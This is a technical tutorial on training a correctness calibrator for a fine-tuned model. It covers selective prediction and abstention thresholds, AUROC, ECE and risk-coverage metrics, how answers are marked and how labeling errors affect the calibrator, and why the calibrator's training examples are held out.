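# Training a calibrator on held-out correctness labels to estimate whether a fine-tuned model's answer is right

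## What does a correctness calibrator do, and how is it judged?

A correctness calibrator is a model that estimates how likely another model's answer is to be right. The other model, called the base model, performs a task such as answering questions or labelling images. Its developers fine-tuned it by taking a model already trained on general data and training it further on examples of that task. The calibrator takes an input and the base model's answer and returns an estimated probability that the answer is correct. People can use that probability to decide which answers to act on and which to check or withhold.

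The base model's own probabilities can be badly wrong. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested UnifiedQA, a language model fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. When asked whether cell division, digestion, photosynthesis or respiration has oxygen and sugar as its products, UnifiedQA gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis, the right answer, 0.00. It also gave a probability of 0.91 to a wrong answer on a question about who cannot commit civil disobedience. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a user would get little warning of an error.

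Overconfidence is common but not universal. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study of large language models, found good calibration when the models chose among explicit options. The match between probability and accuracy generally improved with model size, and it also depended on how the researchers formatted the question. A developer therefore has to measure overconfidence for the model at hand.

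Some notation helps from here on. Write x for the input, Y(x) for the set of candidate answers, and f(y | x) for the probability that the base model assigns to candidate y. The base model's answer, ŷ, is the candidate with the highest probability. The cheapest confidence score is that probability itself, which researchers call MaxProb:

MaxProb(x) = max f(y | x), over all y in Y(x)

MaxProb needs no further training, so it is the baseline a calibrator has to beat. It is a better baseline than the photosynthesis question suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and found that right answers tend to have a higher top probability than wrong ones.

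To train a calibrator, a developer runs the base model on a held-out set of labelled examples that were not used in fine-tuning. The developer compares each answer with the known right answer and records a correctness label, "correct" or "incorrect". The calibrator learns to predict these labels, while the base model stays fixed. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) uses the probability that the calibrator assigns to "correct" as the confidence score. For the photosynthesis question, the label would be "incorrect", and the best a calibrator could do is give "respiration" a low score, without replacing it with "photosynthesis".

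### Abstaining: threshold, coverage and risk

The usual way to act on a confidence score is selective prediction. The system returns ŷ when its confidence c(x) reaches a threshold γ, and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(γ) = (number of inputs with c(x) ≥ γ) / (number of all inputs)

risk(γ) = (number of wrong answers with c(x) ≥ γ) / (number of inputs with c(x) ≥ γ)

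Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. An operator can choose a target risk and maximize coverage, or choose a target coverage and minimize risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the risk, asking for an error rate of at most 1%. Their base model sorted small photographs into ten categories with about 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold on MaxProb. On about 5,000 other images, the system answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. Abstaining on roughly a fifth of the images cut the error rate to about a seventh of the base model's. They did this without a calibrator, so a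 calibrator is worth training only if it improves on this kind of result.

Whether to abstain depends on the base model as well as the question. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes selective prediction from identifying unanswerable questions, where the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. Even when the passage clearly contains the answer, the system should abstain if the base model would get it wrong.

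### Ranking answers and matching accuracy

People ask two different things of a confidence score. They want it to rank right answers above wrong ones, and they want its values to match actual accuracy, so that answers with a score of 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time. A score can do either without the other. Suppose a base model gives five answers, three right and two wrong, and two invented scores rate them:

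| Answer | Correctness label | Bunched score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | correct | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | incorrect | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | incorrect | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The bunched score ranks the answers perfectly, since a threshold of 0.965 keeps every right answer and drops every wrong one. But its values average 0.97, far above the 60% of answers that are right. The flat score matches the accuracy exactly but doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust.

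AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the threshold moves. The five answers make six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The bunched score ranks the correct answer higher in all six, so its AUROC is 1. The flat score ties on all six, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If answers 3 and 4 swapped their bunched scores, one pair would be out of order and the AUROC would fall to 5/6, or about 0.83.

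Because AUROC ignores the values of the scores, it can be high even when wrong answers have high scores. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on handwritten digits, MaxProb had an AUROC of 97% although wrong answers had an average probability of 86%, because right answers usually had higher ones. AUROC can also be high despite many false alarms when errors are rare, and the digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of images. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how many flagged answers are errors. For finding errors it was 48%, well above the 1.7% of a random score but far below the 97% AUROC.

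Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how well the values match accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into M bins of equal width according to their confidence, say 0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin B they take the gap between the share of right answers, acc(B), and the average confidence, conf(B). They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions |B| in it:

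ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over the M bins

With ten bins, all five bunched scores fall into the top bin, and the ECE is |0.60 − 0.97| = 0.37. The flat score has an ECE of 0, as does any score that gives every answer the base model's average accuracy, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a calibrator is useful.

ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can differ in which answers they put into the bins. Guo and colleagues include only the answer the model chose, while Jiang and colleagues include every candidate answer. Jiang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.222 for UnifiedQA on a hard multiple-choice test where it was right 43.7% of the time.

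The risk-coverage curve also measures ranking, but in terms closer to what an operator cares about. It plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. For the bunched score, risk is zero at 20%, 40% and 60% coverage, then rises to 25% when answer 4 is included and to 40% when the system answers everything. The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. The average over these five points is 0.13, and swapping the scores of answers 3 and 4 would raise it to about 0.20. With the flat score, any threshold accepts either every answer or none, and choosing among the ties at random would give an expected risk of 40% at every coverage level.

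Even perfect ranking cannot bring this area to zero, because at full coverage the system has to give its wrong answers too. Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, works out the floor. Let R be the base model's error rate on the whole test set. A perfect score keeps the risk at zero until coverage reaches 1 − R, where the right answers run out. At any higher coverage x, the system has given x − (1 − R) wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so the risk is (x − (1 − R)) / x. Integrating from 1 − R to 1 gives

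lowest possible area = R + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)

For a base model that is wrong 38% of the time, the floor is about 0.084, which papers often write as 8.4. A calibrator can only remove the area above that floor. A smaller area may therefore just mean a better base model, so a fair comparison of two confidence scores uses the same base model.

Several papers use "AUC" for the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, but elsewhere it usually means AUROC, where higher is better. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) describes its AUROC as the area under a plot of risk against coverage, yet treats higher values as better. The quickest way to tell which metric a table shows is usually to check whether higher or lower values are treated as better.

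Whether the score's ranking or its values matter more depends on the use. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that for abstention the score only has to rank answers, and one can find the threshold from labelled data. The values matter when a person reads the score as a probability or another program combines it with other evidence. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure. The two demands are related, because a score that is overconfident on only some kinds of question will rank wrong answers of those kinds above right answers of other kinds.

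### Why the calibrator's own accuracy misleads

A calibrator classifies answers as correct or incorrect, and its accuracy mostly reflects how unbalanced those two classes are. Zhang and colleagues trained calibrators for two base models on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. One base model, a small version of the language model T5, generated answers from the question alone and was right only 25.5% of the time. A calibrator that labeled every answer "incorrect" would therefore be 74.5% accurate. But it would give every answer the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and it couldn't help anyone choose which answers to trust.

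Their trained calibrators did much better than that, but accuracy still puts them in a misleading order:

| Base model | Base model's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "incorrect" | Trained calibrator's accuracy | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, generating answers | 25.5% | 74.5% | 91.6% | 11.3% |
| DPR, retrieving passages and extracting answers | 41.0% | 59.0% | 77.3% | 30.5% |

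The last column is the largest share of questions the system can answer while getting 80% of those answers right. The T5 system's calibrator is more accurate, at 91.6% against 77.3% for the DPR system's, but the DPR system can answer nearly three times as many questions at the same standard. The two calibrators improve on always saying "incorrect" by about the same amount, 17 and 18 points.

Coverage also favors more accurate base models, because they have more right answers to offer. With perfect ranking, a system could keep all its right answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total. That would give a maximum coverage of 32% for T5 and 51% for DPR. The T5 system reaches about a third of its maximum and the DPR system about three fifths, so the DPR system is still ahead, but by less than the raw coverage suggests.

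### Where the method comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than neural language models. Kamath traces it to a 1957 character-recognition system by Chow, which rejected ambiguous inputs. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named and analysed the trade-off between risk and coverage.

The second model comes from a separate line of work. Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, classifiers whose raw score z is not a probability. Platt trained the classifier, then fitted an S-shaped function to turn its scores into probabilities: σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) and the data determine a and b. Guo and colleagues describe a version for neural networks in which the developer fits a and b on held-out data while the network stays fixed. This method already contains much of the later one,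 but its only input is one score, and it normally adjusts that score without changing the order of the answers.

Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, gave the second model more information. Their base model turned English descriptions into programs, such as one that sets a phone to full volume at 7am on weekdays. They computed several signs of uncertainty for each output and trained an ensemble of decision trees on held-out data to predict the output's quality. On a dataset of home and phone automations, the trees' confidence had a rank correlation of 0.625 with output quality, against 0.477 for the base model's own probability. On a dataset of Python code, the figures were 0.793 and 0.694. They scored quality with partial credit on the automation data, which was too noisy for exact matches, and by exact match on the Python code, which is effectively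 a correctness label. Dong and colleagues note that machine translation and earlier question-answering systems had already used confidence estimation.

Kamath and colleagues brought the method to neural question answering in 2020. They trained a calibrator to decide when a system should abstain from answering, given a mix of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. Most later work on calibrators for question answering starts from their paper, which helped establish "calibrator" as the name for the second model.

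Calibration here means training a classifier on correctness labels, using any inputs that help it tell right answers from wrong ones. The simplest version rescales a single score. The term also has a narrower meaning, which is adjusting a model's probabilities until they match its accuracy. Researchers in this area often care more about ranking than about matching accuracy. Zhang and colleagues leave ECE out of their evaluation because they treat the calibrator as a binary classifier.

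## How is the calibrator built, step by step?

Starting from a fine-tuned base model f and a held-out set, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze f, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run f on every held-out input xᵢ. Save its answer ŷᵢ and the probabilities it gave to the leading candidates.
3. Compare ŷᵢ with the known right answer and record the correctness label: zᵢ = 1 for "correct", zᵢ = 0 for "incorrect".
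4. Turn each input and answer into a short list of numbers φᵢ, called features, such as MaxProb and the length of the passage.
5. Fit a classifier g that predicts zᵢ from φᵢ.
6. For a new input x, run f, compute the features φ and take c(x) = g(φ), the classifier's probability of "correct", as the confidence.
7. Choose the abstention threshold γ, using labelled examples that played no part in step 5.

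The base model has to stay frozen because the labels mark its current answers as right or wrong. If the developer fine-tunes it again, some answers will change, and the developer will need to repeat steps 2 to 7.

Any binary classifier can serve as g. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which is a set of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data. Each tree sorts a new answer into a group of similar training answers and returns the share of that group that was correct. The forest averages these shares. Kamath and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which is easier to follow by hand, and a small neural network, but both did slightly worse.

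### An example with logistic regression

Suppose the base model answers questions about a passage, and step 5 produced this formula (the numbers are invented):

c = σ(−1 + 3 × MaxProb − 0.002 × passage length in words)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from Platt's method. Four answers would get these scores:

| MaxProb | Passage length | Sum inside σ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 words | 1.4 | 0.80 |
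| 0.9 | 800 words | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 150 words | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 800 words | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The calibrator gives very different scores to the top two answers, which MaxProb can't distinguish. It also ranks an answer with a MaxProb of 0.7 on a short passage above one with a MaxProb of 0.9 on a long passage, which Platt's method normally can't do. In this formula, an extra 150 words in the passage offsets a 0.1 increase in MaxProb, and no answer about an 800-word passage can score above 0.60.

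The fitting software uses the correctness labels to find the coefficients that minimize the average loss on the training examples. The loss is −ln(c) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for an incorrect one, where c is the calibrator's confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of about 1.6, while one with a confidence of 0.52 has a loss of about 0.7. If the base model made more mistakes on long passages than its MaxProb suggested, the software can reduce the loss by making the coefficient for length negative. If length made no difference once MaxProb was known, the coefficient would be near zero.

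When a logistic regression is fitted this way, with a constant term and no penalty on large coefficients, its average confidence on the training examples exactly equals the share of them marked correct. So if the marking is too harsh, the confidence scores will be too low on average.

### Setting the threshold

To meet a target error rate, the developer sorts the labelled examples from highest to lowest confidence and accepts as many from the top as possible without exceeding the target. The confidence of the last accepted example becomes the threshold, γ. Because γ was tuned to those examples, the developer needs to check the error rate on other examples. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, used half of its questions to choose γ and the other half to test it. With a target of 30%, the system answered 27% of the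 test questions and got 24% of those wrong.

If the scores match actual accuracy, you can calculate the threshold for answering from the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. For example, if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering does more good than harm on average when the score c satisfies c > 4(1 − c), or c > 0.8.

A developer can also correct the scores before choosing a threshold. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, used isotonic regression, which replaces raw scores with observed accuracies and never gives a higher score a lower value, though it may create ties. Their system returned an answer from the model's memory if the corrected score reached a threshold, and otherwise searched Wikipedia and tried again, up to four times. They chose a threshold of 0.6 because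 it gave the most right answers within a limit on the average number of attempts.

### What should the calibrator predict?

The usual training target is the binary correctness label, which treats a confident mistake and a hesitant one alike. In their 2022 comparison of methods, Varshney and colleagues also tried a graded target:

target = 0.5 + MaxProb/2 if the answer is correct
target = 0.5 − MaxProb/2 if it is incorrect

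With a MaxProb of 0.9, the target is 0.95 for a correct answer and 0.05 for an incorrect one. With a MaxProb of 0.4, the targets are 0.70 and 0.30. The calibrator is now a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class.

The graded target has a drawback. Let m be MaxProb and p the true chance that the answer is right. A regression model that minimizes squared error aims for the average target, which is

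p(0.5 + m/2) + (1 − p)(0.5 − m/2) = 0.5 + m(p − 0.5)

This value can rank answers differently from their probability of being correct. An answer with m = 0.9 and p = 0.70 gets 0.68, while one with m = 0.5 and p = 0.75 gets about 0.63, so the second ranks lower even though it is more likely to be right. The target adds no evidence about correctness, since MaxProb is already one of the calibrator's inputs. If it helps, it must do so by making the pattern easier to learn from limited data. In the 2022 comparison, calibrators with either target beat MaxProb only slightly in most tests without misleading inputs.

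Difficulty scores do bring in new information. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2020), in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, ran the base model on the held-out examples after each epoch, or full pass through the fine-tuning data. They averaged the probability it gave to the right answer each time. Call this average s. The difficulty is 1 − s, so an example that the model gets right from early on counts as easy. They built one target by putting s in place of MaxProb in the graded formula, and another that combines the two:

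target = 0.5 + max(s, MaxProb)/2 if correct
target = 0.5 − min(s, MaxProb)/2 if incorrect

Here are two invented examples with three epochs each. In the first, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, so s = 0.7 and the final answer is correct. In the second, it falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1, so s = 0.2, and the model ends up giving a wrong answer a probability of 0.9.

| Target | Correct answer (MaxProb 0.9, s = 0.7) | Incorrect answer (MaxProb 0.9, s = 0.2) |
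|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 1 | 0 |
| Graded by MaxProb | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Graded by difficulty | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The confident mistake gets a target of 0.05 with MaxProb, but 0.40 when difficulty is factored in. It is a little odd that, among wrong answers, harder examples get higher targets, since the model tends to get harder examples wrong.

On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the calibrator trained on the combined target still removed 15.8% of the avoidable area under MaxProb's risk-coverage curve, compared with 9.0% for a calibrator trained on binary labels. On MRPC, a set of possible paraphrases, the combined target gave a 6.2% improvement, while binary labels made the result 0.8% worse. The two calibrators also used different features, so the target may not explain the whole difference. Better evidence comes from the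 researchers' comparison within their own method, where the combined target beat the other two graded targets.

Difficulty scores are needed only in training, so they don't slow the system down in use. Computing them requires a copy of the base model from every epoch, which someone who has only the finished model can't get.

### Marking the answers

All of these targets depend on knowing which answers are right. For classification, a program compares the model's label with the correct one. Multiple-choice questions are nearly as easy to mark. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, checked only the first token, or piece of text, that the model produced. Free-text answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

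The strictest common rule is exact match, usually against a list of accepted answers. The length of that list affects how well calibrated the model looks. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using one right answer per question. When they accepted any of several listed answers in testing, the model looked underconfident, with about 80% accuracy at a MaxProb of 0.6. When they accepted only one answer per question, MaxProb matched accuracy well. They kept the longer lists for their main results because several answers are often equally correct.

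Even a long list of accepted answers misses some right ones. Kamath and colleagues looked at 100 answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, that their system had given confidently and exact match had marked wrong. In 62% of cases, the answer was a valid alternative to the listed one or a slightly longer or shorter piece of the passage. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the figure was 34%. The samples came from the 1,000 most overconfident errors in each test, where right answers that were marked wrong are likely to be concentrated. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often exact match is wrong overall, but overconfident errors are a good place to look for bad labels. The lists can also contain wrong answers, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found for some TriviaQA questions.

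Looser rules count shared words. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, measures the longest sequence of words two texts share and, in its usual form, penalizes extra words. A typical rule accepts scores of at least 0.3. This rule rejects the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" when the listed answer is "Paris", because the score is only 0.29. It also accepts the wrong answer "the city of Lyon", which scores 0.75 against the listed answer "the city of Paris".

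A language model can instead judge whether the base model's answer means the same as the reference answer, given the question. Kapoor and colleagues compared such judges with human marks on exam questions from five subjects. They also tested a rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer, which would accept "a bank run" where the right answer is "run", meaning the way of moving. The rule's estimate of the base model's accuracy differed from the human estimate by 16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points in philosophy, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the rule in anatomy and mathematics. The comparison may also understate every method's labeling errors, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out in an accuracy estimate. Both kinds of error still put wrong labels in the calibrator's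 training data.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters as well. *Addressing Pitfalls* found that the same judge model can give different marks under different prompts. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving one judge three sets of instructions:

- The strict version accepts aliases and spelling variants but rejects partial answers when the question asks for something more specific. It accepts a rough date only if the question asks for no more precision than that.
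- The alias-friendly version accepts any answer that refers to the same person, thing or value as a listed answer, including stage names and abbreviations. It rejects vague categories.
- The third version makes the judge work out what kind of answer the question requires before comparing. It ignores extra wording as long as the final answer is clear.

They kept an example only if all three marks agreed, which removed 2.3% of the examples for their main base model. A person who re-marked 100 examples without seeing the judge's marks gave the same mark for 98. This strongly supports the labels, at least on questions with short factual answers. But the three marks aren't independent, since they all came from the same model. Dropping the disputed examples also means neither training nor testing covers the answers that are hardest to mark.

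Whoever builds the calibrator also has to decide how to label "I don't know". Liu and colleagues count it as incorrect under their strict instructions. *CHORD* (2026), which describes a detector for made-up answers, puts it in the same class as correct answers because admitting ignorance isn't a false statement. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to different calibrators. With *CHORD*'s labels, a calibrator should learn to give "I don't know" a high score, and a selective system would then count it as an answered question.

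### What wrong marks do to the calibrator

The choice of marking rule can greatly change the labels. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that a word-overlap rule marked 25.9% of answers to 790 questions as correct and a further 36.5% as ambiguous, while a language model marked 54.6% of the same answers as correct. A calibrator trained on the word-overlap marks would be much less confident on average than one trained on the language model's marks.

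The damage depends on which answers get the wrong marks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it marks correct, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it marks incorrect. Developers can estimate both from a small set of answers that people have also marked. Suppose the two rates are the same for every kind of question. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the chance that it gets the mark "correct" is

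q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p) = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)p

The calibrator learns this value instead of p. As long as q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1, the value rises with p, so the answers keep the same ranking, but the scores are inaccurate as probabilities. If a rule rejects 30% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, the calibrator learns 0.7p. Its scores should then stay at or below 0.7, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would answer almost nothing. A developer who knows q₁ and q₀ can invert the formula to recover p. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking also stays the same under many kinds of error whose rate varies from one input to another.

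Some marking errors change how the calibrator ranks answers. Suppose a word-overlap rule marks 95% of right short answers as correct but only 50% of right long ones, and never marks a wrong answer as correct. A long answer with a 90% chance of being right gets a learned score of 0.45, while a short answer with a 60% chance gets 0.57 and ranks higher. If answer length is available to the calibrator, it will learn to give long answers lower scores because of the marking rule.

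Testing won't reveal this if the test answers went through the same rule. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what wrong marks do to a measured AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of "correct" marks that are right, and b the share of "incorrect" marks that are right. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, their result simplifies to

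measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.75, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71. Every score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best calibrator should still rank first, given enough test data. But random errors can change which calibrator ranks first in practice. When *MCQA-Eval* (2025) added simulated noise to the marks, the ranking of confidence measures became unstable.

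If errors in the correctness labels and the confidence score both depend on answer length, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and more test data won't fix it. Santilli and colleagues found this bias in practice. Answer length alone was competitive with purpose-built confidence methods when several common word-overlap rules labeled the answers, but it ranked last when language models judged them.

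*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured this effect on a score based on the average probability of the words in an answer. For Mistral's answers to real search queries, the score's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L marks and 0.584 with marks from a language model judge. With a different model on trivia questions, the AUROC instead rose from 0.733 to 0.789 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. To see which marks were better, the researchers had people mark 200 answers. Agreement with the human marks was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the 200 were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed.

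Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to mark answers, after checking its marks against human marks on the same task. They also warn against using the same model to produce the confidence score, since its marking errors may then correlate with its confidence and make the score look better than it is.

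## Why must the calibrator's examples be held out, and how many are needed?

A calibrator learns from the fine-tuned model's mistakes, and the model makes few mistakes on its fine-tuning data. Suppose it gets 99% of its fine-tuning examples right but only 80% of new ones. Then 10,000 fine-tuning examples yield 100 errors, while 2,000 held-out examples yield 400. The 100 errors are also likely to be unusual cases, such as mislabeled examples, because the model got them wrong even after training on their labels.

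The model's probabilities on its fine-tuning examples are misleading too. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer on each of these examples, so an answer with a MaxProb of 0.95 is almost always right. On new inputs, answers with the same MaxProb may be right much less often. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, trained a classifier to tell cars from trucks, using the same 10,000 images repeatedly, and tracked ECE on those images and on new ones. Early in training, ECE was below 0.05 on both, although the classifier still got more than 20% of new images wrong. By the end, ECE was close to zero on the training images but had risen almost to the error rate on new ones. This happens when a model gives nearly every answer a probability near 1, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is then about equal to the share of wrong answers.

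Carrell and colleagues also found a rough limit on the damage across several kinds of network:

|ECE on new data − ECE on training data| ≤ |error rate on new data − error rate on training data|

They present this as a pattern in their experiments, with exceptions, not a theorem. It suggests that holding data out matters most when the base model does much better on its fine-tuning data than on new data. If its accuracy is 99% on fine-tuning data and 80% on new data, the limit allows a gap of 0.19. With 82% and 80%, the limit allows only 0.02, and training the calibrator on fine-tuning data would do less harm.

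A calibrator trained on fine-tuning data inherits both problems. In the 99% example, a logistic regression's confidence would average 0.99 on its training examples and would probably stay close to that on new inputs, where only 80% of answers are right.

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, show how badly this can go. They trained correctness predictors on the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested them on 50,000 other images. One base model classified 83.9% of the test images correctly. A predictor trained with the usual loss gave a score above 0.5 to 99.99% of the right answers and 99.98% of the wrong ones. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the predictor's AUROC was only 0.52. With a loss designed to push right and wrong answers further apart,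 the AUROC rose to 0.74 on the same training images, so the choice of loss explains part of the failure. Luo and colleagues didn't try training on held-out images, so we don't know how much that would have helped.

### The case for using the training set

Some researchers use the base model's training set on purpose, because it is much larger than any set they could afford to hold out. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, did this for image classifiers. Their calibrator, ConfidNet, is a small neural network that takes the base model's internal features as input. Instead of a correctness label, it predicts the true class probability, which is the probability that the base model gave to the right answer y*:

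TCP(x) = f(y* | x)

Varshney and colleagues averaged this same quantity over epochs to get their difficulty score. TCP equals MaxProb when the base model is right and is lower when the model is wrong, because another class then has the highest probability. The true class y* is unknown for a new image, so ConfidNet has to estimate TCP from the image's features.

With K classes, TCP comes with two guarantees:

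- If TCP is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have a higher probability.
- If TCP is below 1/K, the answer is wrong. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K, and the true class doesn't have it.

Between the two limits, the answer can be right or wrong. With ten classes and a TCP of 0.4, the answer is right if the next most likely class has a probability of 0.3, and wrong if another class has 0.6. Corbière and colleagues found little overlap in practice between the TCP values of right and wrong answers. But the guarantees apply to the real TCP, and ConfidNet's estimate of it can be wrong.

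TCP is an attractive target because it varies even when nearly every answer is right. A binary label is 1 for every correct answer, while TCP might be 0.99 for a comfortable success and 0.55 for a narrow one. Corbière and colleagues compared the two targets using the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors, where higher is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, TCP scored 49.9% and binary labels 48.0%. On street scenes, where the base model labels every pixel, TCP scored 50.5% and binary labels 49.0%.

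They also tried training ConfidNet on a validation set, made by holding out 10% of the examples. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated that comparison over five runs. The table gives the same precision-recall measure, in percent:

| Images and base model | MaxProb | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 47.3 | 59.7 | 38.2 |
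| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 36.1 | 45.5 | 31.9 |
| House numbers | 46.2 | 48.6 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

On the digits and house numbers, the held-out version did worse than MaxProb, which needs no calibrator. Corbière and colleagues attribute the digit results to a shortage of errors to learn from. The digit models were more than 97% accurate on both training and validation images, so a validation set with a tenth of the images had far fewer errors. Holding out more images would have made the base model worse.

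CIFAR-100 is the closest to a fair test. The base model was 95.6% accurate on training images and 66.0% accurate on validation images. If 1,000 labelled images were split into 900 for training and 100 for validation, the model would make about 40 errors on the training images and 34 on the validation images. With error counts this close, the two versions of ConfidNet also performed about equally, and their 0.3-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The experiments are therefore a good argument against holding out a small set when the base model is nearly perfect, but not when it is right 80% of the time on new data. Corbière and colleagues also expected a validation set to work better with less accurate models.

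The table also measures only ranking. ConfidNet is trained to reproduce the base model's probabilities on the base model's training set, where they are inflated, so anyone who wants to read its scores as probabilities still needs held-out data to correct them.

Later work, including the 2025 benchmark *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, still uses the training-set version. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020) found that learning TCP raised the precision-recall measure on CIFAR-10 from 52.0% with MaxProb to 71.6%, but slightly lowered it on pictures of clothing, from 47.1% to 46.4%. Tsiligkaridis argues that the shortage of errors in the training set biases the learned confidence towards "correct", and proposes adding a penalty when a wrong answer's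 score is too high or a right answer's score is too low. This method did better on both datasets, but Tsiligkaridis also changed how the base model was trained, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

### How many errors are enough?

Counting errors is more useful than counting examples, since errors are usually the scarcer label. The more accurate the base model, the more held-out examples a developer needs to collect the same number of errors. Collecting 400 errors takes about 2,000 examples if the model is 80% accurate, 8,000 if it is 95% accurate and 40,000 if it is 99% accurate.

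The number of examples needed depends on how much the calibrator has to learn. Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest on only seven features, and 3,200 examples were enough for it to beat MaxProb. In the version trained on SQuAD alone, where the base model was about 81% accurate, those examples would include about 600 errors. For large language models, Kapoor and colleagues got useful results from about a thousand marked answers.

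Very small training sets are risky because they make the calibrator's estimates noisy. Suppose one group in a decision tree contains 25 training answers, and the true chance of a right answer in that group is 80%. The observed share of right answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, so it could easily be 72% or 88%, which is enough to rank the group wrongly. A forest reduces this noise by averaging many trees, but every tree draws on the same limited set of errors.

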